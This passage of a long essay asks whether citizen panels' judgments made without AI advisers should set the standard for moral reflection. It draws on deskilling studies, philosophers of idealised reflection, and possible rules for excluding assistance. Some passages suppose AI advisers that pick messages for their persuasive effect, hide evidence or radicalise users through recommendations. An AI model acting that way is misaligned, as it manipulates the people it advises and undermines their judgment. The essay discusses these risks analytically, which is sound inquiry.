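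Someone who has never used AI and someone who used it every day until last week may both work without it today, but the second may have lost a skill or come to organise her work around help she no longer has. Either might serve as a comparator, but the second matters more when human judgment is the fallback, because she will have to cope if the AI adviser fails.

The best evidence about lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines a patient's bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible polyps, growths that sometimes turn into cancer, on the screen as the doctor works. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) that compared how doctors performed without AI before and after they began using it routinely. The share of these unaided examinations in which doctors found adenomas, a common kind of polyp, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

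Sánchez treats this only as a signal, because in a before-and-after study something other than AI may have changed, such as the mix of patients. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of 5,013 examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

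| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they lost access, they did about as well as before they had it, once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. The experienced doctors' performance hardly changed. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the doctors to keep some of the improvement, but found neither a lasting gain nor a loss.

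These results seem to conflict with those of Budzyń and colleagues, who found a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, or a drop of about 27% in the odds of finding an adenoma. For the Norwegian doctors as a group, the 95% interval for the change in odds runs from an 18% fall to an 11% rise, so a drop as large as 27% looks unlikely among them. However, the two studies measured slightly different things, and one had only 13 doctors, three of whom did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

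The less experienced doctors might also have improved through practice, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. Pedersen and colleagues found that time in the study made no significant difference, which counts against this possibility, but a comparison group that never used AI would have been a better test.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared how six doctors, some trained with AI and some without, later performed when working independently. It reported that training with AI improved the quality of their work. The sample was very small, and the doctors were not randomly assigned to their training. But the result suggests that AI may build a skill in someone who is still learning, whatever it does to someone who already has it.

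Unaided performance can also be worse in AI users because they missed a chance to improve. In the last session of their study, which had only 18 participants, Kosmyna and colleagues had the ChatGPT users write without tools. Some of their brain connections were weaker than those of people who had been writing unaided. This may reflect practice rather than damage, since the other group had already written three essays unaided and the ChatGPT users had written none. Stanković and colleagues add that participants were returning to familiar essay questions, and that no group continued with its original tool on a familiar question for comparison.

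Evidence from education is similarly ambiguous. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's use of AI, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve, and they later did worse on supervised test questions. The unaided baseline here is students who studied before ChatGPT existed. The later students may never have learned the material, in which case they did not lose a skill.

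Researchers who take AI away also find that some people don't want to take part. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2026 that software developers in its productivity research were avoiding tasks they might have to do without AI. If developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps them most, a comparison of the remaining tasks will make AI look less useful than it is. The parliament's second panel could have the same problem. If the invitation forbids AI for several weeks, the people who rely on it most may decline, and the panel will then show how well citizens judge without AI when they didn't need it much to begin with.

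### What a fallback has to be tested on

No experiment here tests exactly what a parliament needs to know about its fallback. The colonoscopy studies took AI away from people who had used it for months, but their task was to spot things on a screen. Sánchez found that AI reliably helps doctors with such tasks, while in the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Because AI affects the two skills so differently, they may also fade differently. The political experiments are closer to what a panel does, but their participants used a chatbot for only minutes, too short a time to become dependent on it.

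Average results can also hide the effect of losing AI suddenly. The experienced doctors in Norway each did about 170 examinations on average after losing theirs, so a poor first week might not show in their overall results. If a parliament discovers a fault in its AI adviser halfway through a debate, its citizens need to cope without it that week.

A realistic test would remove only the advisers, since citizens would still have search engines, witnesses and one another. It would give regular users of advisers a hard question and compare them with people who answered similar questions before advisers became common.

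*Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical paper, models unaided ability as a stock that people can build up through deliberate practice, such as working out an argument from scratch or testing themselves without AI. The paper assumes that a person who uses AI only as a tutor, and still does the reasoning herself, doesn't hand over any of her thinking. The evidence from the doctors who trained with AI supports this assumption a little. If it is right, citizens could maintain the fallback partly with the help of advisers, as long as they also practise without them.

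The parliament could find out by running some of its panels without advisers every year, starting before most panels have advisers, and keeping the results. To limit the problem METR had, it could choose the members of these panels at random from people who had already agreed to serve.

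## Earlier attempts to say which influences reflection should exclude

Experiments can show how much an adviser changes people's conclusions and how well people cope after losing that adviser, but not whether the conclusions they reach without AI should serve as a standard. Settling that requires an argument that certain influences make reflection worse.

Moral philosophers have tried for decades to justify excluding some influences from reflection, mostly without AI in mind. Many hold that what is right, or what is good for a person, depends on the outcome of idealised reflection, so they have to say which conditions for thinking are better, and therefore which influences to leave out.

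### Rawls on competent judges

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls hoped to find reasonable principles for settling conflicts of interest by studying the judgments of people who were likely to judge well. He described in detail these people, whom he called competent moral judges, and the circumstances in which their judgments should count.

A competent judge has four characteristics. She needs only normal intelligence. She knows the facts of the case and what an average intelligent person could be expected to know about the world. She is reasonable, which means she follows the evidence, looks for reasons for and against each option, reconsiders her opinion when others bring new reasons, and tries to allow for her own biases. She also has sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict. She knows some of them from her own life, can imagine the others as they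 seem to the people who have them, and considers each as carefully as if it were her own.

Even a competent judge may decide badly when she is frightened or has not heard the evidence. Rawls therefore counted only her "considered judgments", which must meet seven conditions.

| Condition | Rawls's reason |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other | Fear gets in the way of justice |
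| She does not stand to gain directly from her decision | So does partiality |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an everyday one that is not especially hard | People have had a chance to reflect on familiar problems |
| She has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak | Without the facts, only luck produces a just decision |
| She feels certain | Judgments that seem confused even to the person making them are less worth studying |
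| Competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way | Disagreement among competent people undermines confidence |
| She does not consciously apply ethical principles | Rawls wants to test principles against her judgments, which would otherwise be circular |

Rawls's conditions allow outside help. He requires the judge to hear from everyone concerned, and expects her to change her mind if someone in the discussion gives her a good reason. He excludes fear and self-interest, which can affect a person as easily alone as with an adviser.

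Rawls also warned against ideologies that credit one race, class or institution with special knowledge of justice, because they define competence by characteristics that have no known connection with gaining knowledge. A parliament that preferred a verdict simply because no machine had contributed to it would face a similar objection, unless it could explain how the machine's absence helped people find the right answer.

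The rule against consciously applying principles suggests a better reason for leaving AI out. A verdict reached by applying a principle will agree with that principle, so the agreement is not evidence that the principle is sound. Similarly, a parliament that wanted to check its AI adviser's moral views against those of its citizens could not use verdicts the adviser had helped them reach. This reason doesn't depend on AI making people's judgment worse, and it would equally exclude a bishop's advice if the parliament wanted to check the bishop's views. But it only makes the citizens' verdict useful as evidence about the adviser, and does not make that verdict final.

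Rawls would not have counted the panel's verdict on AI systems as a considered judgment, because the question is hard and unfamiliar and competent people disagree about it. He meant to extract principles from easier cases and then apply them to harder ones. Whether this works is disputed. Alican (2017) argues in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics* that Rawls's results were more doctrinaire than such an objective-looking method should have allowed.

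### Firth's ideal observer

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an ethical statement, such as "this act is right", means that any ideal observer would react to the act in a certain way. An online summary from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, lists the observer's six characteristics. The observer is omniscient about non-moral facts and omnipercipient, meaning it can imagine them all vividly at once. It is disinterested, so it favours no particular person or group, and dispassionate, so it feels no emotion, such as jealousy or love, towards particular individuals. It is also consistent and otherwise normal. Firth excluded moral facts from its knowledge because defining rightness by the reactions of someone who already knew what was right would be circular.

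Firth's ideal observer is unbiased and has unlimited information. The organisers reduced the panel's information by taking away its books, experts and discussion, so anyone who takes Firth's observer as a model has no reason to think that the last panel was closer to the truth than the first.

Critics complain that nobody can consult an ideal observer or even reliably imagine how it would react. Its characteristics are also disputed. In *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, an article in an undergraduate philosophy journal, Rankin (2010) argues that an ideal moral reaction must come from a passionate being, because passion motivates people to act and keeps ethics within human reach. This disagreement would matter for a panelist who has grown fond of a chatbot and wants the law to protect it. Firth would exclude the influence of her fondness, while someone who agreed with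 Rankin might think it helps her see what is at stake.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) comes closest to a procedure that a real person could try. Brandt wanted to define rational desires without relying on any prior view of which desires are good. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person confronts the desire with relevant information by repeatedly bringing that information to mind "in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time".

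Brandt's process of reflection uses logic, the findings of the science of the day, and whatever else public evidence supports. Information is relevant if thinking about it would change what the person wants. The process excludes the prestige of other people, evaluative language, external reward and punishment, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. Brandt therefore called it "value-free reflection".

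A panel member might want the law to ignore AI systems because her father always sneered at people who were polite to machines. In Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, she would repeatedly bring to mind what is known about how the systems work and whether they might suffer, without anyone praising or shaming her. Brandt would call her contempt irrational if it faded and rational if it survived, however unattractive it was.

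An AI adviser could roughly follow Brandt's exclusions. It could report the research on whether AI systems can suffer without calling it cruel to delete them, naming famous people who oppose deletion, or praising the user for being open-minded.

The philosopher Adrian Piper argues in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that Brandt's procedure is not value-free, because it favours thinking over intuition and emotion, and self-scrutiny over spontaneous self-expression. She does not regard this as a fault, since she thinks rational dialogue is impossible without some values of this kind. But if she is right, Brandt chose his exclusions partly for the kind of person they favour.

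Brandt's procedure also depends on what *would* happen under repeated reflection. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper quotes Brandt's defence that he had tried to "keep some touch with reality" by calling a desire irrational only if such reflection would actually diminish it. Piper answers that this is still a claim about a hypothetical process, which few people ever complete.

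### Facts have no neutral presentation

Even a person who completed Brandt's procedure might not get a single result. David Velleman (1988) objected that people cannot confront facts directly but need words, pictures, a theory or a metaphor, and that the same fact can move them differently depending on which they use. Brandt's exclusions do not determine which to use, so whether a desire would survive the procedure has no definite answer.

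Deleting an AI system, for example, can be accurately described as erasing a large file of numbers or as destroying the only thing that could continue a particular conversation. Neither description uses evaluative language, but a panel member may feel quite differently about the deletion depending on which one they read. Asking for the most vivid presentation doesn't help either, because a photograph of a rack of computers and a transcript in which the system asks to be spared are both vivid.

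Loeb (1995) agreed that Brandt's account fails on the question of how to present the facts, and thought philosophers should abandon theories that define a person's good by what she would want with full information.

A defender of Brandt could instead ask whether a desire survives every reasonable presentation. If the panel member's contempt for AI systems faded whether she read about numbers or conversations, the lack of a neutral description would not matter in her case. If it faded only under some descriptions, the defender could accept that there is no fact about whether it is rational. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves the question unanswered in the cases where people most want an answer, and someone must still decide which presentations are reasonable.

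Organisers can do something similar on a small scale by giving each panel a differently worded briefing and comparing the verdicts. They can also forbid anyone to choose the wording for its effect on the panel. The result would not be neutral, but it would avoid the kind of selection that worried Christiano.

Velleman's objection applies to human sources too. When the parliament takes away the AI adviser, its citizens still learn the facts through descriptions chosen by the witnesses and the people who wrote the briefing pack.

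### An adviser who has lived every life

Later philosophers tried to improve on Brandt by imagining an adviser for each person. Peter Railton, whom Loeb quotes, says that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed when he considered his situation, and made no errors in reasoning. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind such theories as a "birds-eye point of view" that includes knowing what it would be like to live each of the lives open to us. She calls the imaginary figure with this view the Ideal Advisor.

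One of her objections is that people may not care what their Ideal Advisors want. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her Ideal Advisor must be able to empathise with them. If the person herself lacks empathy, she may not care what an empathetic version of her would recommend.

Rosati also doubts that an Ideal Advisor could exist. Only a certain kind of person can appreciate from the inside a life of close attention to other people's feelings, and only a very different kind can appreciate a life of determined insensitivity to them. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that no stable personality would remain to prefer one to the other.

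The order of experiences therefore matters. An adviser who tried the attentive life first would bring its habits into the obtuse one and might find it unbearable. If she started with the obtuse life, she might find the attentive one exhausting. The idea of full information doesn't make either order the correct one.

In 1994 another philosopher, David Sobel, considered a fix in which the adviser would forget each life before starting the next, then remember them all at the end. But she would still be a particular person when the memories came back, and how they struck her would depend on who she was then.

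A panel has a mild version of the same problem, since its verdict may depend on whether it hears the engineers or the philosophers first. Organisers can test for this by varying the order between panels. Nobody can do this with whole lives, or with the long reflection, which humanity could go through only once.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that an Ideal Advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments threaten theories that require people to know everything about their options, but not theories that require them to know all that they are *capable* of knowing. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, draws a similar distinction. He calls preferences ideal if someone would have them with complete information and unlimited mental ability, and informed if she can form them herself from accurate information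 and careful judgment. He thinks the standard criticisms are serious for ideal preferences but much less so for informed ones.

The reply seems right, and it brings the standard closer to what a real panel could achieve. But someone now has to decide how much information is enough, and Fumagalli accepts that the answer may vary with the person and the choice.

Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers a different part of Rosati's case. Rosati objected that full-information theories identify a person with her present motivations, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu argues that these ideals are among her motivations. The tactless friend may already wish to be kinder, and if so, an empathetic adviser's recommendations would have some authority for her. Murphy (1999) argues that the usual reasons for appealing to idealised information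 are not good enough, and prefers to drop the appeal altogether.

Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) offers the most useful reply for thinking about AI. Shemmer argues that a fully informed version of me could reasonably want me to acquire a desire only if I have some rational way to acquire it. What it can reasonably want for me is therefore limited by the information it could reliably convey, and cannot depend on changes of desire that it could not publicly justify. If this holds for a better-informed version of me, it is hard to see why an AI adviser should have more authority. A panel member who cannot follow the adviser's argument might trust its report of a fact, but she would have no rational way to adopt its values.

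### Influences that subvert reflection

Rawls, Firth and Brandt each tried to list in advance what good reflection includes and excludes. Gerald Dworkin, a philosopher who wrote about autonomy in the 1970s and 1980s, started from what makes a person's desires her own. He argued that she must identify with them, and must have come to do so with *procedural independence*, meaning without influences that subvert her ability to reflect critically. These include hypnotic suggestion, manipulation, coercive persuasion and subliminal messages. Dworkin thought nobody is free from all influence, and he distinguished subversive influences from those that promote or improve critical reflection.

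On Dworkin's view, people can be autonomous without making up their own minds about everything. A monk who has thought carefully about his vow of obedience, and still wants to keep it, may be autonomous even though he does what his abbot tells him. A panel member who has good reasons to rely on an expert witness, or on an AI adviser, could be autonomous in the same way.

Dworkin saw the need to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence on some principle, which is harder than listing examples. But his definition relies on the word "subvert", which already means influencing someone in a bad way, so to that extent it renames the distinction without explaining it. Two people can accept the definition and still disagree about whether a chatbot's flattering tone counts.

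But Dworkin's change of question helps, because organisers can ask what an influence did to a person's ability to weigh reasons instead of whether it came from outside. Some of this is measurable. After a session with the adviser, organisers can test whether a participant can still give the best case for the other side, whether she notices an error that researchers have planted in the adviser's argument, and whether she reconsiders if a claim she relied on turns out to be false. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which is a bad sign by Dworkin's test. Their persuaders included human debaters as well as AI systems.

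Tests of critical ability fail when an influence changes what a person counts as a reason. After reading a philosopher on animal minds, someone may start to treat a lobster's struggles as a reason not to boil it. She may reason as well as she did before and pass every such test. She would once have dismissed the change as sentimental, but now she thinks she has noticed something she used to miss. To say whether the book improved or subverted her reflection, we need a view about whether the lobster's struggles really are a reason not to boil it, or at least about which changes of this kind are legitimate. Her agreement to the change matters, but her answer may depend on whether we ask her before or after it.

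In *The Value Change Problem* (2023), a series of online essays, Nora Ammann argues from three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems can increasingly affect how they change. She concludes that AI developers have to consider two dangers. Their systems may cause illegitimate changes in people's values and may also prevent legitimate ones, for instance by encouraging people to settle on simplified versions of what they care about.

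Keeping AI out guards against illegitimate change but could also prevent legitimate change, so Ammann's distinction gives no general reason to prefer verdicts reached without AI. Like Dworkin, she needs a further account of what makes a change legitimate, but her argument for taking the problem seriously doesn't depend on having a complete one.

### Many procedures, and no fact that selects one

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) considers the view that something is valuable for a person if she would value it after going through some idealising procedure. The view is appealing because it allows people to be wrong about what they value even if nothing has value independently of what anyone cares about. But such procedures can differ in what the person learns and in what order, how long she reflects, whom she talks to, and whether she becomes more intelligent.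 Carlsmith sees no guarantee that they would all lead to the same values, and no fact that makes one of them the right one.

A person cannot ask her idealised self which reflection procedure to use, because she needs a procedure before she has an idealised self to ask. Two procedures might each produce someone who was sure that her own was the better one. Carlsmith also imagines "galaxy Joe", a hugely expanded version of himself whose values he might find incomprehensible or horrible. Galaxy Joe may have understood something that Carlsmith has not, or the procedure may have scrambled his values.

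People who believe in moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks can favour the conditions for reflection that make people most likely to find those truths. *Against Utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why most defenders of idealised reflection cannot do this. They think the ideal response makes something valuable, so there is no independent truth for it to match.

Those who can take it still have to discover which conditions work, with no direct way to check their answers. Their best option may be to borrow from subjects where answers can be checked. Fear, bribes and missing evidence make people worse at judging matters of fact, so they probably make people worse at judging moral questions too. This is a good argument for most of Rawls's exclusions. It does not yet support excluding AI in general, since AI sometimes improves people's judgment, as it did for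 the less experienced doctors in Norway.

Someone can accept all of Carlsmith's points and still hope that reasonable procedures mostly agree. The choice between them then matters only where they disagree, and there one can say that the question has no determinate answer, or that people must at some point decide what to care about instead of trying to discover it. The parliament could take the same approach with its panels. If citizens reach the same verdict with and without an adviser, with different briefings and in different orders, the parliament has more reason to trust that verdict than any single panel could provide. If the verdicts differ, it should not automatically prefer the one reached without AI.

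The other panel's verdict can still win if the parliament finds that the adviser hid evidence, relied on its prestige, or chose its words for their effect on each member. Rawls, Brandt and Dworkin together give grounds for discounting a verdict shaped in those ways, and the same grounds would apply to a dishonest expert. The other panel's verdict then deserves more weight because it is free of those faults, provided that it has no comparable ones.

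Purely unassisted judgment is a much worse standard. Someone with no access to facts or to other people's testimony would break Rawls's rule that the judge must look into the case and hear everyone concerned. She would also be further from Firth's observer than the rest of us are, and would have almost nothing to reflect on in cognitive psychotherapy.

If the adviser is one of the systems that the parliament might leave unprotected, Rawls's rules would bar it from deciding the case, because it may stand to gain from the outcome. But the rules also require that everyone concerned have a fair chance to speak. If the system has interests of its own, which is part of what the panel has to find out, the parliament would break the rules by refusing to hear it.

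## Which forms of assistance to exclude

The organisers of the second panel still need a rule about what its members may use. A ban on AI systems from the invitation to the vote would be easy to check, but it would take away the app that lets a member with little English follow the evidence. It also would not cover an expert witness who prepared her testimony with a chatbot. To decide how to handle these cases, the organisers have to say what they are trying to keep out.

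Researchers could exclude assistance from the baseline based on where it comes from, what it does, whether people can check it, whether someone designed it to persuade, whether everyone relies on it, or when it appeared.

### AI out, humans in

The organisers currently decide which assistance to exclude by its source. They exclude AI but allow help from any human, however biased. The obvious reason is that the parliament asked what citizens think.

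Theories of democracy offer a better reason to exclude chatbots. The political theorist Lowry Pressly has lectured on what we may lose, and perhaps gain, when sophisticated machines become partners in democratic deliberation, according to the abstract in UC Santa Cruz's *Philosophy Colloquium* (2025). An argument that we lose something can start from an idea common among theorists of deliberative democracy, that citizens owe one another reasons for a law because it will bind them all. A panel member who argues for a law will have to live under it, and the others can hold her to what she said. A chatbot may argue better, but it will not have to live under the law, and nobody can hold it to account as a fellow citizen.

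The argument that chatbots are not fellow citizens who will live under the law is a good one against giving a chatbot a seat and a vote. It is a weaker argument against letting members consult one, because members also consult books and can hear testimony from a foreign engineer who will never live under the law. The argument is shakier still for this panel, which is considering a law about deleting AI systems. If those systems have interests, the law affects them more than anyone.

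Human sources also have faults. *Machine Advisors* (Špecián, 2024) proposes using language models in place of the human experts who advise democratic assemblies. Human experts are scarce, may have ties to industry, face pressure to agree with their peers, and sometimes sound more certain than they should. Špecián accepts that a model's answers carry values from its training, but a model has no career ambitions. He thinks that deliberation and majority voting protect an assembly against bad advice from either source.

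The source rule also misses AI help that arrives through a person. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people in Britain six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer offering $300. Participants read short advice for or against the selfish option, then rated on a 100-point scale what the person should do. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from a human with a doctorate in philosophy.

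People who read selfish advice gave answers roughly 13 points more selfish than people who read unselfish advice. Attributing the advice to a philosopher or to an AI system made no detectable difference to this effect, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. So if a witness reads out a chatbot's paragraph as her own, it may influence the panel as much as if the panel had consulted the chatbot directly.

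### Whether AI differs in kind from earlier aids

The source rule makes most sense if AI is a new kind of thing. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) deny that today's large models are intelligent agents. They compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A price, for instance, compresses many details about production into one number, so buyers don't need to understand how the product is made. A language model similarly compresses an enormous body of text, losing some of the information in it.

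Farrell and his co-authors give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application and is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants. By the same reasoning, a panel member who asks for arguments against deleting AI systems is hearing from the many people who have written about animals, slavery and software. It would then be odd to forbid the chatbot and allow newspapers and official statistics. Farrell and his co-authors also note that societies learned to live with earlier technologies by building institutions around them, such as editors, peer review and libel law. This suggests regulating how a panel uses AI instead of banning it.

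Farrell and colleagues concede that future systems might be more like agents and would then raise different questions. Since they wrote in early 2025, developers have built systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so that concession may now apply to more AI systems. But even a system that is not an agent can differ from print in ways that matter to a panel, such as by replying to a reader's objections.

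A follow-up essay, *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), grants that AI is more than a repeat of earlier social technologies. It explains that AI models do well in common situations in exchange for doing worse in rare ones, and may give no sign of which kind they are in. Many details of how they work also remain obscure. This would concern a panel discussing something as unusual as the legal protection of software.

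An AI adviser answers each person individually, works in ways that are hard to inspect, and can advise everybody at once. None of these features is unique to AI. A good campaigner adapts to each listener, an expert may be unable to explain a hunch, and a national broadcaster reaches everyone. But the combination of all three, at very little cost, seems new. People who disagree about whether that makes AI a new kind of assistance could still agree on which features worry them, and exclude any assistance that has those features, whether or not it comes from AI.

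### Information in, recommendations out

One such feature is that an adviser can make the decision for people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a way to say how far this has gone. Their model, which engineers have used for deciding what to automate, divides a task into four functions:

1. acquiring information
2. analysing it
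3. selecting a decision
4. carrying the decision out

A machine can take over any of these to any degree. For the panel, an AI system could find research on whether AI systems can suffer, compare the studies, recommend a verdict, and cast the votes. The rule "information in, recommendations out" would allow the first two and exclude the last two. This rule is attractive because members keep the part of the work that the parliament asked them to do.

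It is hard to draw a line between degrees of assistance. A system that lists every option leaves the decision to the panel, while one that names the best option nearly makes it. A system that cuts twenty options down to three falls between them, because it doesn't recommend an option, but it rejects seventeen on the members' behalf. Analysis has the same problem because, as Špecián argues, an adviser always has to decide what to put first, what to leave out and how to frame the rest. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn in their abstract that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Members who receive a tidy comparison of the studies will probably ask different questions from members who had to read them.

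Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, works out the strictest version of the function rule. He borrows the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovering an idea and justifying it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but the dream is not evidence for it. Similarly, Rivelli lets AI help people find possible solutions to an ethical problem but does not count its output as a reason to adopt them.

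In his procedure, software first maps the existing literature on the problem. A small group of experts chooses a guiding principle and works with a language model to turn it into several precise, step-by-step proposals. Then a committee of different people, working without AI, debates the proposals. It chooses one, amending it if necessary, or sends them all back. The committee must justify its choice independently and record each member's reasons and any dissent. After adoption, the institution must monitor the results and revise the policy if they are not what it expected.

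The model still influences which proposals reach the committee. Suppose it drafts three for the parliament. One would protect all AI systems, another would protect those that pass a test, and the third would protect none. Nobody thinks of a fourth option, which would let owners delete a system as long as a public archive keeps a copy. The committee could give excellent reasons for choosing among the three without considering the fourth. It can send proposals back, but that helps only if somebody notices that one is missing.

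Rivelli's argument for denying AI any weight in justification is also open to question. He holds that no machine can learn from texts alone which moral framework to adopt, because facts about what people have written do not settle what anyone ought to do, so a human must supply the basic values. Even if he is right, an AI system could still give good reasons once it has those values. If a chatbot points out that two of the committee's principles conflict, they conflict no matter who noticed it. A more plausible reading of the rule is that committee members must be able to defend every step themselves and never answer a challenge with "the model recommended it".

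### Help that people can check

Organisers who are mainly worried about bad advice could exclude any help that members cannot inspect or contest, and allow AI that gives its reasons and sources. The same rule would apply to human advisers, so it would exclude an anonymous expert report with no references.

Members can often check advice without understanding the adviser, as they can check a sum without knowing how a calculator works. Checking is harder when the advice is to give one consideration more weight than another. Members may then want to know why the adviser favours that consideration, and they are unlikely to find out by examining an AI system's inner workings. A human expert may not fully know her own reasons either, though members can ask what she stands to gain.

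The quality rule also depends on people using their chance to check. Further experiments by Landes and colleagues cast doubt on whether they do. In one, 490 people first asked a chatbot for advice about various problems, and half of them used a version set to give useless answers. It told someone whose teammates were not doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and to keep at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this version far below the good one. But when both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about the laptop or a used car, people followed it to about the same extent.

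The next experiment varied the reasons given for the advice. All 663 participants chatted with the good version, which then recommended the selfish option in a dilemma. Some participants read ordinary arguments for it, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Others read a bare recommendation followed by a neutral description of the dilemma. A last group read absurd arguments, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

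On average, people became about 8 points more selfish on the 100-point scale whether they read the ordinary arguments or only the bare recommendation. People who read the absurd arguments moved about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that "seems good enough" and stop trusting it only when something is obviously wrong.

There are less worrying explanations. Participants could easily have thought of the ordinary arguments themselves, in which case reading them added nothing. The dilemmas were hypothetical, and a panel with several days and other members to argue with may examine what it hears more carefully. The researchers had not predicted that absurd arguments would backfire, so they advise caution about that result. But if people check advice only for obvious nonsense, a rule that admits everything checkable will let in a lot of plausible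 bad advice.

The organisers could do more to make members check AI advice. Špecián suggests having AI advisers debate each other and write dissenting opinions. The organisers could also require members to state the best objection to a piece of advice before relying on it.

### Help designed to persuade

Paul Christiano imagines an attacker who writes several messages and sends whichever moves the listener furthest. Someone who chooses messages this way will use a sound argument or a misleading one, depending on which works. This is the main reason to exclude assistance that its makers have optimised to persuade. Excluding it also fits Gerald Dworkin's demand that people form their views without influences that subvert their ability to reflect.

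Excluding material meant to persuade would exclude much of the best moral argument. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to turn readers against slavery, and she chose scenes that would make them weep. A panel that allowed only material by people who didn't want to change anyone's mind would have heard little from abolitionists. MacAskill wants humanity to reflect because people may be as wrong now as Aristotle was about slavery. They are unlikely to discover such errors if nobody may try to convince them.

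Aims are also hard to identify, so organisers could ask about methods instead. They could exclude material if somebody tested or predicted how different versions would affect an audience and kept the most effective one. This rule would allow Stowe's novel but exclude a campaign advertisement that outperformed forty alternatives in trials.

But it would also exclude some well-meant tools, such as the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements of what a group has in common. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, it generates many possible statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, and returns the winner of a simulated election. Participants endorsed its statements more than those of human mediators. This method is uncomfortably close to that of Christiano's attacker, except that the attacker fixes the conclusion beforehand, while the Habermas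 Machine looks for whatever the participants will accept. A group might still endorse a statement because it is pleasantly vague.

The aim rule also misses unintended influence. The recommender that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist has only the objective of collecting points, and nobody designed it to convince him of anything.

### Help that everyone shares

Two people who ask the same adviser may make the same mistake. The 18th-century French mathematician Condorcet showed why this matters for a vote. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each of 11 panel members has a 60% chance of finding it. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority is right is the sum of the chances that exactly 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 or 11 of them are:

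P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), for k = 6 to 11, which is about 0.75

Now suppose all 11 members follow an adviser who is right 70% of the time. Each member is right more often than before, but the majority is right only when the adviser is, so the panel's chance of being right falls from 75% to 70%. With 101 members, it falls from about 98% to 70%.

This is a strong reason to worry about a whole country consulting a few AI systems, even good ones. Farrell and colleagues add that a few companies own the large models, and that these models may make culture more uniform because they are most accurate about what is common in their training data. Giving each person a different chatbot might not help much, since Hewitt and colleagues found similar effects across the models they tested.

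The calculation only holds, however, if the question has a right answer, and some people deny that moral questions do. It also requires members to do better than chance. If each had only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 11 would be right about 25% of the time, and the members would do better to follow almost any adviser. The calculation also requires their errors to be independent, and real people's errors never fully are, because they went to similar schools and read the same newspapers.

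Taken literally, the independence rule would also exclude the panel's briefing pack, its witnesses and most of its discussion. Deliberative polls give everyone the same balanced materials so that participants can argue about the same facts. A more sensible rule would forbid the panel to rely on only one shared source, so that members could compare the pack with witnesses who had not helped to write it. That rule would allow an AI adviser as one source among several, provided the witnesses and the people who wrote the pack had not all consulted it too.

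### Help from before a given year

Physicists who build sensitive radiation detectors have sought out steel made before the first nuclear test in 1945, because later steel often contains traces of fallout. Organisers could similarly allow only text published before 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. They could then check a book's publication date instead of investigating how it was written. This is the only rule that reliably excludes undisclosed AI writing.

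A rule limiting the panel to material from before 2022 would work badly, because members deciding whether current AI systems deserve protection could read nothing about those systems. It would exclude a careful new study written by hand but admit older propaganda. It also would not remove AI's influence, since personalised feeds and machine translation were common well before 2022, and the members have spent the years since then among people who use chatbots.

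The date rule works better for records than for people. A parliament that kept the detailed verdicts of panels from 2015 could compare them with later verdicts on the same question, knowing that no chatbot had shaped the earlier ones. It could not create such records afterwards.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the six rules to five kinds of help. The source rule concerns only AI, while the others also apply to humans. Under the date rule, people may speak but may not use any tool or text from 2022 or later.

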